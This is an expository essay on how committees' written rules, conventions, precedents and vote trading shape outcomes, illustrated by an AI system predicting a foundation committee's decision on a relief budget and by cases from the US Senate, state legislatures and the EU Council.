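# Written rules and unwritten conventions in a committee's real procedure

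## Why a simulated committee needs a stated procedure

A committee's real procedure is the way its members reach decisions. It includes both the written rules they have adopted and the unwritten practices they expect one another to respect. The two can differ, as when a committee whose bylaws call for a majority vote goes years without a contested one. This difference matters to anyone who has to predict what a committee will do, which can include an AI system acting on its behalf.

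Suppose a committee of seven people runs a charitable foundation and has instructed an AI system to pay out its grants, with directions about who qualifies and how much each programme may spend. The relief fund stands at $20,000. A flood then damages the buildings of a dozen grantees, and nothing in the instructions covers relief on that scale. The committee does not meet for another month, so the system tries to predict what the seven would decide about the fund if they could discuss it for as long as they needed, and it acts on the prediction. This imagined or simulated discussion is the committee's extended deliberation.

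Simulating the committee's decision requires a procedure as well as the members' opinions. Unless discussion brings all seven members to the same figure, the committee needs a way to turn their views into one budget, and committees do that in very different ways.

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to act on what people would decide under better conditions comes from writing on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduced it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would have asked for had he known, box B, his volition, as distinct from his decision. He proposed that a powerful AI should act on the volition of humankind, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the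 people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together". The last condition means the AI must try to predict how people would influence one another, and not what each would conclude "alone in a padded cell".

Yudkowsky also had to explain how the separate volitions combine. "Coherence is not a simple question of a majority vote," he wrote. A weak, confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%, and preventing an outcome would take less agreement than bringing one about. These are in effect voting rules, which Yudkowsky had to invent because humankind has no bylaws. A committee already has bylaws and usually many customs, so an AI that applied Yudkowsky's rules to the relief fund would replace the members' own procedure with one they never adopted.

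Christiano (2012) tried to make a related idea precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI its goal by pointing to a process that would work the goal out, instead of writing the goal down. Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, his version was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, not that it solved the problem of controlling AI. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, his summary for the forum LessWrong, he describes the core of the proposal as taking an emulation of one human, putting it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values it eventually decides on. The AI would only have to reason about the likely result of this process, not run it.

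That scheme starts with a single person, but in the discussion under the post, Christiano expected that the emulated person would soon create a community to work alongside, perhaps from copies of themselves or of others. A critic replied that organising such a group, and keeping everyone's values from drifting, was "far too hard for one person". Such a community would also need a way to settle its disagreements.

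Filling a gap in a foundation's instructions is a far more modest task. Yudkowsky measures the "distance" of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. When the distance is short, the person would readily agree with the result on hearing it. A relief budget is a short-distance question, and the members can correct the answer at their next meeting. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a similar task, called AI-delegated deliberation, in which a person writes their own input, an agent deliberates in their absence, and the person can inspect and correct what the agent contributed in their name.

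The system should often wait and ask. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI likewise leaves a problem pending and calls a programmer when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. But waiting can favor one side. It leaves the fund at 20 for a month, which may be exactly what one member wanted and the other six did not.

### Rules, conventions and habits

A committee's written rules are the procedures set out in its charter, bylaws, standing rules and any manual it has adopted. A convention is an unwritten practice that members treat as binding, and they criticise or punish anyone who breaks it. A habit is something members regularly do but do not feel bound to keep doing. For example, the foundation's members have a habit if they always take the same seats but nobody minds when a newcomer sits elsewhere. If they rebuke a chair for forcing a vote while the committee was still split, they have a convention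 against forcing votes.

Five practices account for much of the distance between the text and the way members decide:

- The consensus norm is the convention of seeking a decision that nearly all members accept, although the rules let a smaller majority decide.
- Unanimous consent is approval by the absence of objection. The chair asks whether anyone objects, hears nothing, and the matter passes; in this way a committee can also set aside many of its written rules.
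- Vote trading, or logrolling, means supporting another member's proposal in return for support on one's own.
- Seniority deference gives longer-serving or higher-ranking members posts, speaking order or extra weight because of their standing.
- Precedent is an earlier ruling or decision that members treat as a guide to how a rule applies now.

These five are not all unwritten. A committee may have a bylaw on unanimous consent but no written rule on trading votes, and deference to senior members can be a convention in one committee and only a habit in another.

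### Seven members and one budget

In the relief fund example, the seven members want budgets of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 after discussion ends. If they agree on nothing, the status quo of 20 stays in force. Each member prefers the option closer to their own figure, and accepts a proposal that is as close as the alternative. The member who wants 80 is the chair. Nobody's opinion changes from here on, so any difference in the outcome comes from the procedure.

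Under the first procedure, open amendment with majority rule, any member may propose any figure, and four votes carry it. Once someone has proposed 50, no other figure can displace it. A move to 60 attracts only the three members at 60, 70 and 80, and a move to 40 attracts only the three at 20, 30 and 40. The committee therefore settles on 50, the median member's figure. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, credit this result to Bowen (1943) and Black (1958), among others. It requires that each voter have a single favourite and like other options less the further they lie from it. It also depends, as they stress, on competition between proposals.

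Now suppose that only the chair can make a proposal, and the other members can only accept or reject it. A member whose ideal budget is *x* is *x* − 20 away from the status quo, and will accept a budget up to *x* − 20 above that ideal. The highest offer that member accepts is therefore *x* + (*x* − 20), or 2*x* − 20.

| Member's ideal budget | Highest offer accepted in place of 20 | Votes for an offer at that level |
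|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 7 |
| 30 | 40 | 6 |
| 40 | 60 | 5 |
| 50 | 80 | 4 |
| 60 | 100 | 3 |
| 70 | 120 | 2 |
| 80 | 140 | 1 |

Under majority rule the chair needs four votes, and the cheapest four are those of the members at 50, 60, 70 and 80. The member at 50 is the hardest of these to satisfy. An offer of 80 leaves that member 30 away, exactly as far as the status quo does, so the member accepts and the chair gets 80. (If members refused when indifferent, the chair would offer a shade less. Romer and Rosenthal make the same assumption about ties and call it unimportant.)

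If the same chair needs six votes of seven, the member at 30 has to agree too, and will go no higher than 40. The chair prefers 40 to 20, so they offer 40 and it passes. If the chair needs all seven votes, the member at 20, who already has their ideal budget, refuses every increase, and the fund stays at 20.

So the same seven people, with the same opinions, decide on 50, 80, 40 or 20, depending on which of the four descriptions fits them. Each description is a candidate procedure, meaning a full account of how the committee might really decide, precise enough to predict an outcome. The foundation's bylaws may require only a majority. But if the chair never puts a proposal forward without the support of six members, and the others would punish a chair who did, the committee would really decide on 40, while a system that relied on the bylaws alone would predict 50 or 80.

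The figure of 40 depends on near-unanimity being a convention. If it is only a habit, a chair who wants 80 can drop it when it is inconvenient and pass 80 with four votes. The figure also depends on the fallback rule, which determines what happens when the usual way of deciding fails. The calculation assumed that a failed proposal leaves the fund at 20. If failure instead leads to an ordinary majority vote with open amendments, everyone can foresee that the vote would end at 50. The four members at 20, 30, 40 and 50 would then turn down anything higher, and the chair could do no better than 50. The change in fallback rule therefore moves the result from 40 to 50, even though the committee still seeks six votes.

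Other practices also change the budget. A precedent that members may not amend relief proposals turns open amendment into a take-it-or-leave-it offer and raises the budget from 50 to 80. Vote trading can loosen the six-vote requirement. If the chair promises the member at 30 a favour worth as much to that member as 20 on the budget, that member will accept up to 60. The member at 40 will also accept up to 60, so the chair gets 60 instead of 40. If seniority makes the member at 40 the chair, that member can propose 40 under plain majority rule and win. A budget of 40 in the minutes is therefore consistent with either a strong consensus norm or a moderate chair. Because a single decision is not enough to distinguish the two, economists who estimate models of real committees use many.

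Romer and Rosenthal were mainly interested in the status quo. Their proposer wants the largest budget that can pass, and they show that the worse the status quo is for the voters, the more the proposer gains from controlling the agenda. In the foundation's case, under majority rule, the chair could get at most 70 if the status quo were 30 and at most 60 if it were 40, and no increase could pass if it were 50 or more. Their real-world example is Oregon, where a school board needed the voters' approval each year for any budget above a statutory amount. That amount grew by 6% a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, so neither the board nor its current spending affected what would happen after a "no" vote. The model is deliberately simple, covering a single vote among people who know one another's preferences and leaving out vote trading and coalitions.

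Allowing more than one round of voting changes the chair's power again. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a proposer who can make a series of proposals, each tailored to the result of the last vote. Even if voters anticipate this, the proposer gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, provided that preferences meet a condition called manipulability. That condition holds in many richer settings, such as dividing money among several recipients. It fails for the foundation's single figure, since a budget already at 50 stays there however many proposals the chair makes. If the members were also deciding who receives the money, the number of proposals the chair may make could matter as much as the number of votes needed to pass one.

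### What happens when nobody states the procedure

Long discussion doesn't remove the need for a stated procedure, because it can narrow disagreement without ending it. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) includes a small exploratory study of 20 people who discussed the ethics of AI-assisted hiring in five groups. On a scale built from five survey questions, the average views of those with and without job-hunting experience were 2.592 apart before they read about the topic and 0.599 apart after they had discussed it. In two of the study's three set-ups, simulated versions of the same participants closed the gap only about a third as much. On the reasoning task in the paper's title, however, the simulated groups agreed too much. A language model's tendency to agree or disagree may therefore not match the committee's.

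A designer who doesn't specify a procedure still chooses one. Averaging the seven figures is a procedure, and so is letting simulated members talk until the transcript looks finished. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) openly describes workshops in which a single AI system plays five experts under one fixed protocol. The system takes up one item at a time, and in later phases works through the items in batches to stay within the amount of text it can handle at once. That is a sensible reason for a research tool, but no real committee orders its agenda for that reason, and the order of business can affect outcomes.

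A stated procedure also makes errors easier to trace. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) reports that groups of AI models can reach different decisions from nearly identical starting points, even when exact reruns give identical results. When the same models ran through a commercial interface, nominally identical runs were also unstable at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random variation. If a simulation of the foundation gives 40 on one run and 50 on the next, an observer who knows that the program was applying the six-vote convention can look for the fault. Otherwise the observer cannot tell whether the simulated members drifted or the program switched procedures.

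### Finding a practice and letting it count

The foundation's AI has to find out how the seven members really decide, which is a question of fact about the minutes, the votes and how members treat colleagues who break ranks. Someone also has to decide whether a practice, once found, should shape decisions made in the committee's name. Even if the evidence shows beyond doubt that the chair trades favours for votes, the members may not want a machine to spend their money based on favours that nobody has actually done.

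Courts face similar questions about statutes. *Statutes’ Domains and Judges’ Prerogatives* recounts that Frank Easterbrook opened a 1983 article by asking when a court interprets a statute and when it instead holds the statute inapplicable. The foundation's instructions raise the same question, because their silence about floods may mean that the committee left the matter open, or that it wanted no spending beyond 20 without a meeting. In a 1991 US Supreme Court case, a litigant relied on what Congress would have decided if it had considered the point. The Court replied that the argument "profoundly mistakes our role". Easterbrook (2010), in *Judges as Honest Agents*, argues that judges have no authority to decide cases that way. On that view, even a perfect prediction of Congress's choice would not have helped the litigant. A committee can give its AI this authority, but it has to decide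 how far the authority extends.

Yudkowsky's procedure starts with a version of this question. The AI is to ask whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it asks what that volition favours. The foundation's members could answer the same question about their six-vote convention or their chair's favours, but only after someone has described those practices accurately enough for the members to recognise them.

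## Reading the written rules and what they say about custom

Collecting a committee's written rules is the quickest part of finding out how it decides. These rules limit what any custom can do, and many include a line or two on how far members may rely on custom.

For the foundation, the relevant documents would be the state's law on nonprofit organisations, the charter, the bylaws, any standing rules, and the manual of procedure that covers whatever those leave out. They would also include written agreements between factions, and resolutions, because committees often change their procedure by resolution without updating the rulebook. Wood (2019), in *Rules and Procedures in the U.S. House of Representatives*, her testimony to Congress for the National Conference of State Legislatures, describes one such agreement from Wisconsin. After two turbulent years, the majority leaders of the state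 Assembly chose in 2013 to negotiate a memorandum with the minority instead of changing the rules. Under it, the leaders of both parties meet privately before each session day to agree on time limits for debate, an arrangement that someone who read only the Assembly's rules would miss.

The US Senate's documents are similarly spread across several sources. A guide from the Congressional Research Service (2008), which advises Congress, covers the Senate Manual, the publications of committees and offices, and the rules of the party conferences, which are each party's organisation of its senators.

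A manual can apply even where nobody voted to adopt it. Erickson (2018) counted 77 American legislative chambers that use *Mason's Manual of Legislative Procedure* when their own rules don't cover a question, and at least seven that have adopted no manual. According to Church Law & Tax, a legal publication for churches, a manual that members of a private body have used by common consent for long enough probably binds them as if they had adopted it. The edition also matters, because many churches adopted the original or an early version of *Robert's Rules of Order* and may have to settle disputes by obsolete rules unless they specified the most recent revision.

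### Where the manuals rank custom

Henry Martyn Robert, an army engineer, had to preside over a church meeting in 1863 and knew nothing about procedure. The meeting was a disaster, and he went on to write the best-known American manual on the subject, *Robert's Rules of Order* (1876). He had little faith in custom, and wrote that because "customs are so slightly established" in the United States, no society should try to do business without adopting a manual.

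Under the manual's twelfth edition (2020), a custom that conflicts with a written rule gives way to the rule if a member raises a point of order. A point of order is a claim that the meeting is breaking a rule, and the chair has to decide it. *Questions & Answers*, a column on parliamentary procedure, cites paragraph 2:25 of the manual for this. Under the same paragraph, members are to keep following a custom that nothing written contradicts until a majority decides otherwise.

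*Mason's Manual of Legislative Procedure* (Mason 1953) ranks the sources of procedural rules and puts custom last. Colorado's legislature uses the manual but usually follows a different order, as Pelegrin (2014) explained to its members in *The Principles of Parliamentary Procedure*.

| Rank | Mason's Manual, 1953 edition | Colorado's usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constitution | State constitution and court opinions on it |
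| 2 | Statutes or charter | Rules the two houses have adopted |
| 3 | Adopted rules | Custom and usage |
| 4 | Adopted manual | Statutes on legislative procedure |
| 5 | General parliamentary law | Adopted manuals |
| 6 | Customs and usages | General parliamentary law |

Mason also lists court decisions and gives each one the rank of the rule it interprets. A practice that contradicts the manual but none of the chamber's own rules would yield to the manual under Mason's order and override it under Colorado's. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which lists a 2020 edition, updates the manual about every ten years, so the ranking in the edition a chamber has adopted is the one that applies.

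Mason also gives custom more weight than his ranking suggests. He describes a manual as a compilation of the usages and precedents of legislative bodies, so the manual he ranks above a chamber's own customs is largely a written record of other chambers' customs. He distinguishes precedents, which are decisions by the presiding officer, or by the members on appeal, after someone has questioned a point of procedure, from usages, which are established practices that may never have been challenged. Because precedents are a source of general parliamentary law, they rank one step above local usages and one step below an adopted manual. Elsewhere in the book, however, Mason writes that an established practice "may be said to govern", and that a presiding officer should look to other bodies only where the chamber has no practice or precedent of its own.

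Some chambers settle in their own rules whether custom outranks the parliamentary manual. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Article IX* applies Mason's only where it is consistent with the House's rules and with "established custom and usage", which puts custom above the manual. California Globe's *The Role of Mason's Manual* quotes the rules of California's two houses. The Assembly's rule names the latest edition of Mason's as the authority in cases its other rules do not cover, while the Senate's names Mason's "or the custom and usage of the Senate" and leaves open which prevails when they conflict. Robert warned in 1876 that anyone who wants a legislature's exact method must consult that body's own manual.

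### A custom that nobody challenges

Under Robert's rule, a custom that contradicts the bylaws stays in operation until somebody objects, and it can last for decades. A system that read the foundation's bylaws and struck out every practice inconsistent with them would describe the committee as if someone had already raised a point of order against each one.

Suppose the bylaws allow any member to propose a relief budget, but by custom only the chair does, and the others vote yes or no. Under majority rule, this custom lets the chair get a budget of 80, while a successful point of order would bring it down to the median of 50. Five of the seven members prefer 50 to 80, including the member whose ideal is 60. Any of the five could end the custom by raising a point of order, and if the chair ruled against it, they have enough votes to overturn the ruling. Anyone who predicts 80 therefore has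 to explain why none of the five raises one.

Members may well have a reason not to challenge a custom that conflicts with a written rule. In Colorado, members can appeal a presiding officer's ruling, but Pelegrin reports that they very rarely do, and that they treat an appeal as a call for a vote of no confidence in that officer. This convention protects other customs from challenge. Members may also not know the rule, or may expect to want the custom's protection themselves next year.

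According to Mason, only the members of a body may complain that it has broken its own parliamentary rules, and a city council can waive a rule just by failing to follow it. He treats the breach as a suspension of the rule, provided that those who broke it had the power to change it. But courts will strike down what a council does in violation of a statute or charter.

Many consensus norms are customs that break no rule, so a point of order has no effect on them. Colorado's Joint Budget Committee has six members, three from each house. Wood told Congress that, by practice, the committee recommends a budget bill only if all six support it, which gives the minority party considerable influence over the budget. Members who decline to support a bill until their colleagues agree are using the discretion that any voting rule leaves them. The foundation's six-vote convention works the same way if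 the bylaws never require the chair to put a proposal to the vote. A member who dislikes the convention would have to change the bylaws or persuade the chair, and the bylaws can't settle whether the chair feels bound by it.

Wood reports that her organisation regards frequent suspension of a rule and frequent appeals to custom as signs that a legislature should revise its rules. Bylaws that a committee revises often are a better guide to what it does than bylaws that nobody has changed in thirty years.

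### Unanimous consent

Many written rules go unused because members skip them by unanimous consent. The chair or a member asks, for example, that the committee approve the minutes or take up item six before item two. If everyone stays silent, the decision has the same force as a vote. If one person objects, the request fails and the committee returns to its ordinary procedure, usually a motion, debate and a vote.

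An objection to unanimous consent sends the proposal to the ordinary procedure, so how much the objection matters depends on how slow or demanding that procedure is. If the foundation's chair asks for unanimous consent to a budget of 40, the member who wants 20 can object, but the committee then votes and 40 passes by six to one. If the committee is between meetings and the bylaws let it act by email only when every member agrees, the same objection keeps the budget at 20 until the next meeting.

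Silence is also weak evidence of agreement, because the member at 20 may see that the vote is lost and let 40 go through to save time.

Members cannot waive some rules, even by consent. *Robert's Rules*, as Church Law & Tax quotes it, forbids suspending a bylaw "no matter how large the vote", unless the bylaw provides for its own suspension or only governs the conduct of meetings. In the publication's example, a church is in the middle of a building project and its members want to keep a helpful contractor on the board beyond the six years the bylaws allow. They can amend the bylaws, but in most cases they cannot suspend them, even unanimously.

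The US Senate's ordinary procedure is so slow that the chamber normally works by consent. Senators can usually speak for as long as they like, both on a bill and on the motion to take it up, unless 60 of them vote to end the debate. The party leaders therefore negotiate time agreements, which set rules for a single bill, and put them to the chamber as requests for unanimous consent. An agreement may specify which amendments senators can offer, how many hours each side has and when the vote takes place. It can also require 60 votes for an amendment that would otherwise need a majority. Once senators have accepted it, only another unanimous consent request can change it. R Street Institute's *How the Senate keeps track of its precedents* classes such requests as standing orders, which have the same effect on proceedings as the standing rules, according to LegBranch's *Senate rules of procedure*.

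Leaders rarely make a request without knowing whether anyone will object. Their staff first send it to every senator's office with a deadline for replies, and they count silence as agreement. Senators call this hotlining. A senator who would object tells the party leader, and this notice is called a hold. Leaders respect holds because they expect the senator would otherwise object on the floor, where dealing with the objection could take days. No standing rule created holds, but since 2011 a standing order has required senators to publish them in the *Congressional Record*.

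A leader can override a hold by going through the full procedure, which is feasible for one important nomination but not for hundreds of routine ones. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville objected for most of the year to the usual group approval of senior military promotions, to protest a Defense Department policy on travel for abortions. No rule gave him a veto, and few senators wanted the promotions to fail, but more than 400 were waiting when he dropped most of his objections in December. The Senate approved them the same day.

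The Senate passes most bills by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote. Anyone reconstructing its procedure from roll calls alone would see only a minority of its decisions, and those decisions are unusually contested.

### Precedent against an unchanged text

The R Street Institute calls precedents the most important procedural authority in the Senate's daily operation. They often fill gaps in the rules. On nominations, however, senators have used them to reverse a rule whose wording is still in the rulebook.

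Rule XXII of the Senate's standing rules sets out how the Senate ends a debate, known as cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and after a delay the Senate votes on it. The motion needs the votes of three-fifths of all senators "duly chosen and sworn", which is 60 when there are no vacancies. Ending debate on a change to the standing rules requires two-thirds of those present and voting. The rule makes no exception for nominations.

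On 21 November 2013 Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, raised a point of order that cloture on any nomination except one to the Supreme Court needed only a majority. The presiding officer rejected this, as the wording of the rule required. Reid appealed, which put the ruling to a vote of the Senate that a simple majority would decide. Senators overturned the ruling by 52 votes to 48, and Reid's claim became the precedent. Opponents can normally debate an appeal at length, but Reid made his while the Senate was dealing with a question that allowed no debate, so they could not use debate to block it.

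Republicans, who had voted against the change, extended it when they held the majority. In April 2017 Democrats blocked cloture on Neil Gorsuch's nomination to the Supreme Court. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, raised a point of order that the 2013 precedent also covered the Supreme Court. The chair ruled against him, and the Senate overturned the ruling, again by 52 to 48. In September 2025 Republicans won another appeal, 53 to 45, that let a majority take up large groups of lower-ranking nominees under a single resolution. Before that, a minority could make the Senate spend time on each nominee separately. The 2025 change did not cover judges or cabinet secretaries.

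| Business before the Senate | Votes for cloture under the wording of Rule XXII | Votes for cloture under precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A bill | 60 | 60 |
| A change to the standing rules | Two-thirds of those voting | Two-thirds of those voting |
| An executive or lower-court nomination | 60 | A majority of those voting, since 2013 |
| A Supreme Court nomination | 60 | A majority of those voting, since 2017 |

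Reid could not have changed the wording of the rule with 52 votes, because the minority could have prolonged debate on the amendment until two-thirds of those voting agreed to end it. Appealing the chair's ruling required only a majority. Mason, writing about state and local bodies, held that a majority can always repeal a rule made by an earlier majority, even if the rule requires a larger vote for its own repeal. The Senate has never accepted this as a general principle, but a majority can get much the same result by overruling the chair.

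Some supermajority rules still bind a majority, as in *Blanton v. Hahn*, a 1988 Arizona case recounted by Church Law & Tax. A church's bylaws allowed the congregation to dismiss its pastor by a vote of "three-fourths of the voting members present". Twenty-six members attended, 18 voted to dismiss him and eight did not vote. The pastor's opponents argued that the bylaw meant three-fourths of the votes cast, which would have made the result unanimous. The appeals court read it as three-fourths of those present and entitled to vote, or 20 of the 26, so the pastor stayed. Like Reid, the congregation's majority had tried to reinterpret an inconvenient threshold, but a court could overrule it. By contrast, according to Mason, courts do not review a state legislative house that breaks its own rules in a matter clearly within its power.

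It therefore matters who could review a ruling at the foundation. Suppose its bylaws require six votes for any increase in relief spending, and the four members who want 50 or more vote that flood repairs do not count as relief. If nobody outside the committee can challenge them, the committee may well spend 80, even though the written rule implies spending of 40. If the member at 30 could go to court, the chair has much less reason to try this. It is also unclear whether the four would be willing to do it. Senate majorities could have overruled the chair on nominations long before 2013 but held back.

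### A voting rule that nobody adopted

The annual UN climate conference has a draft rule on voting, but it is not in force. The conference is the meeting of countries that have joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The treaty required them to adopt rules of procedure at their first session, in Berlin in 1995, but they could not agree on draft rule 42, which covers voting. Some versions of the rule allowed a two-thirds majority to decide when all efforts at consensus had failed. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting on matters of substance. Because the treaty also requires consensus to adopt the rules, countries that wanted to keep a veto could block any rule that would remove it.

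Ever since, the conference has applied the draft rules at each session, except for rule 42. It makes substantive decisions by consensus, largely because it has no agreed way to vote on them. (The treaty does allow a three-fourths vote on amendments to the treaty itself, as a last resort.) A system that assumed all the draft rules were in force might conclude that two-thirds of the countries can outvote the rest. It would then badly misjudge the negotiations, because a country that can block a decision has far more bargaining power than one that can be outvoted.

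The draft rules also do not define consensus, and in practice the president of the conference decides when it exists. At Cancún in 2010, Bolivia objected to the final agreements. The president, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, declared them adopted anyway, arguing that consensus does not give one country a veto. Bolivia protested, but the decisions stood. A large group of objectors can still stop a decision, while a small country on its own evidently has less than a full veto, but no document records where the line between the two falls.

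So readers need to check each text's status as well as its wording, because committees keep drafts, expired resolutions and superseded bylaws in the same folder as the rules in force. The conference also shows that an official text may contain no fallback rule.

### What the text still supplies

The charter or bylaws, and rarely custom, determine who the members are, who may vote and who must stand aside. Small provisions on these points can change how many votes a decision needs and where the median member stands. Under the Nevada Senate's *Senate Standing Rules* (2025), when a committee member declares a conflict of interest and abstains, the quorum and the number of votes needed shrink as though that person were not on the committee. A majority of the foundation's seven members is four, but under such a rule three votes are enough if two members have to abstain because they sit on the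 boards of flooded grantees. If those two are the members at 20 and 30, the median moves from 50 to 60.

The text also determines what counts as a decision. Under Mason, a body can never suspend the requirements that it be properly constituted, that a quorum be present, and that more than half of those voting support the action. In *Lecht v. Stewart* (1984), a Rhode Island case that Church Law & Tax also describes, a charity's board of twelve split six to six over its next chair and stayed deadlocked all evening. A model of the members' preferences would have predicted a tie. But one candidate declared a recess and left with his five supporters, and the six who stayed elected the other candidate. The state's Supreme Court upheld the election because a recess needs a majority vote, six of twelve is not a majority, and the charity's quorum was only five.

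Some of these requirements bear directly on a system that acts for a committee. The principles that Pelegrin lists from the introduction to Mason's include that the group must meet in order to act, that every member must receive proper notice, and that there must be an opportunity to debate. A simulated discussion satisfies none of them, so its result is a prediction of a decision. The system's authority to pay out money based on that prediction has to come from an instruction that the committee adopted at a real meeting. Public bodies may not be free to give that instruction. According to Mason, they cannot delegate their powers or responsibilities, even to a committee of their own members. On that account, a city council could use the prediction as advice but could not let it replace a vote. A private association has more freedom because its powers come from an agreement among its members.

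Finally, the written rules give members rights they can insist on whatever the custom is, though some rights take more than one member to exercise. One member can raise a point of order or refuse unanimous consent. In the Nevada Senate, it takes two senators to open a discussion of the presiding officer's ruling and three to force a recorded vote on a matter that would not otherwise have one. A custom of deciding by voice therefore survives there only while fewer than three senators want a recorded vote. The foundation member who wants to keep the fund at 20 can insist on notice, a quorum and a vote before it goes up. But if the bylaws require only a majority, they don't entitle that member to keep it at 20 once the others have voted to raise it.

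## Finding consensus, vote trading and seniority in the record

A committee's bylaws rarely cover the practices that shape its decisions, so evidence of those practices must come from what members did. The foundation's AI could consult the minutes, the recorded votes, the drafts that members exchanged before meetings and the list of past chairs. A consensus norm, vote trading and deference to seniority all leave patterns in these records, but other causes can leave similar ones. Researchers have made the most progress where they could compare a committee's official record with a second one that members did not expect outsiders to see.

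### Unanimous votes in the EU Council

The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from the member states, who adopt most EU laws jointly with the European Parliament. For most of these laws the Council needs only a qualified majority. Until 2014 this meant between 71 and 74% of the votes, and larger states had more votes than smaller ones. It now means 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Ministers can therefore pass a law that several governments oppose, but for most laws the official record shows no opposition.

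Heisenberg (2005), in *The Institution of 'Consensus' in the European Union*, compiled figures for 1994 to 2002. Häge (2012), in *Coalition Building and Consensus in the Council of the European Union*, added data up to 2006 and found that in an average year ministers adopted 82% of legislative acts with no votes against and no abstentions. He counts abstentions because they have the same effect as votes against under qualified majority voting.

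Later counts show less consensus. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi (2025), in *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union*, found opposition to 390 of the 1,154 decisions the Council took between 2010 and 2021. Novak, Rozenberg and Bendjaballah (2020), in *Enduring consensus*, report unusually high opposition in 2018 and 2019, partly because the United Kingdom, then leaving the EU, often abstained alone. EUmatrix, a consultancy that sells research on Council politics, covers more recent years in *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*.

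| Years | Acts adopted with no recorded opposition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2006 | 82% on average | Häge, partly from Heisenberg |
| 2010–2021 | 66% | Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi |
| 2018 | 57%, or 65% if acts that only the UK opposed count as consensual | Novak and colleagues |
| 2019 | 52.5%, or 72% on the same basis | Novak and colleagues |
| 2020–2022 | Over 70% | EUmatrix |
| By March 2025 | Below 60% | EUmatrix |

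Most acts still pass without opposition, though a smaller share do than twenty years ago. Contested decisions usually have few opponents. Of the 390 between 2010 and 2021, 220 had a single opponent and only 35 had five or more.

These rates depend heavily on whether the researcher counts abstentions as opposition. Abstentions make up 55% of all opposing votes in Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi's data, but Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues do not treat them as opposition in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, a public database of 1,635 Council votes. The Council also publishes few votes outside the legislative procedure, and none on the position it takes into negotiations with the Parliament. Häge points out in *Gridlock in EU Council Negotiations* that the Council holds a formal vote only when it is sure the proposal will pass, so the voting data contain almost nothing about proposals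 that a minority blocked. To find those, he traced the Council's internal documents on every legislative proposal published between 2004 and 2025.

### Why losing governments vote yes

A government that votes for a law may still have lost the argument over it. *The Opacity of Consensus* (Novak, 2011) draws on 45 interviews with Council members between 2006 and 2008. They said that the presidency, the government whose turn it is to chair the Council, wants to pass as many laws as it can and stops negotiating as soon as it has a qualified majority. It then states that the majority exists instead of calling a vote, and the proposal passes if nobody objects.

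Governments on the losing side usually drop their opposition. A recorded defeat looks like a failed negotiation to voters at home and can weaken the minister. It can also annoy the presidency and the European Commission, which drafts the proposals, and so reduce the government's influence in the next negotiation. Novak's interviewees mentioned two exceptions. The presidency will not marginalise a large state against its will, and it may delay a law that threatens a state's vital interests.

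On this account, the Council has a convention about how losers behave, and the majority makes few extra concessions to win them over. Novak's later work with Rozenberg and Bendjaballah, based on 99 interviews, puts more weight on a norm of consensus itself. One official said in 2007 that a presidency always seeks a large majority, to avoid bitterness. Another said in 2012 that the presidency avoids votes so that opponents aren't exposed. Both may be right about different laws, but their descriptions imply different outcomes.

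In the foundation's budget decision, if the chair needs only four votes and the three losers then vote with the majority, the minutes record seven votes for 80. If the chair really needs six votes and the one loser then votes with the majority, the minutes record seven votes for 40. Both count as unanimous decisions, so telling them apart requires measuring how far the budget is from the figures that members wanted before the meeting.

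*Issue-specific policy-positions and voting in the Council* (Høyland and Hansen, 2014) makes this kind of comparison, combining Council votes with data on the position each government took during negotiations. In the simplest model, a government votes for a law if the law is closer to its position than existing policy is, which is the same rule the foundation's members follow. An early version of the analysis covered 44 controversial directives and found only a very weak relationship between positions and votes. Governments were more supportive than the model predicted, as a consensus norm would suggest, except on issues that mattered a great deal to them. The published article is more favourable to the model, concluding that positions do guide votes, especially when the analysis includes estimates of missing positions.

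Positions are often missing from the record. In a negotiation over batteries that Häge reconstructed, five of the 25 governments had no recorded position as late as November 2004. If silent governments tend to be content, leaving them out makes the remaining votes look harder to explain than they are. The foundation's minutes would have the same problem, since they probably quote the members who complained.

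Recorded opposition is ambiguous too. According to Novak, a minister who knows a law will pass anyway may vote against it to impress a lobby or an electorate. Pircher and Farjam (2021), in *Oppositional voting in the Council of the EU between 2010 and 2019*, found that Euroscepticism and the left–right positions of national parties strongly affect how governments vote. A rise in "no" votes may therefore reflect domestic politics rather than a change in bargaining inside the Council.

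### Consensus as a by-product

Häge offers an explanation of the Council's record without assuming a consensus norm. In his account, governments want only to avoid being ignored, and the surest way is to join a group large enough to block a decision. If every government belongs to such a group, no decision can pass without the support of all the groups, and the result looks like consensus.

He tested the idea with a computer simulation. Each simulated government starts at a random point on a grid that represents two policy issues. The governments then take turns. A government whose group is already large enough to block stays where it is. Otherwise it joins the nearest other group if that group is at least as large as its own. The negotiation ends in consensus when every government belongs to a blocking group. It ends in a contested vote if one group becomes large enough to pass the law while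 some governments are still outside any blocking group.

With 25 governments and a threshold of 72%, it takes 18 to pass a law and eight to block one. In a typical run, the governments had formed two groups after three rounds, one of 12 and one of 13. Each group could block a law but not pass one alone, so the two had to agree.

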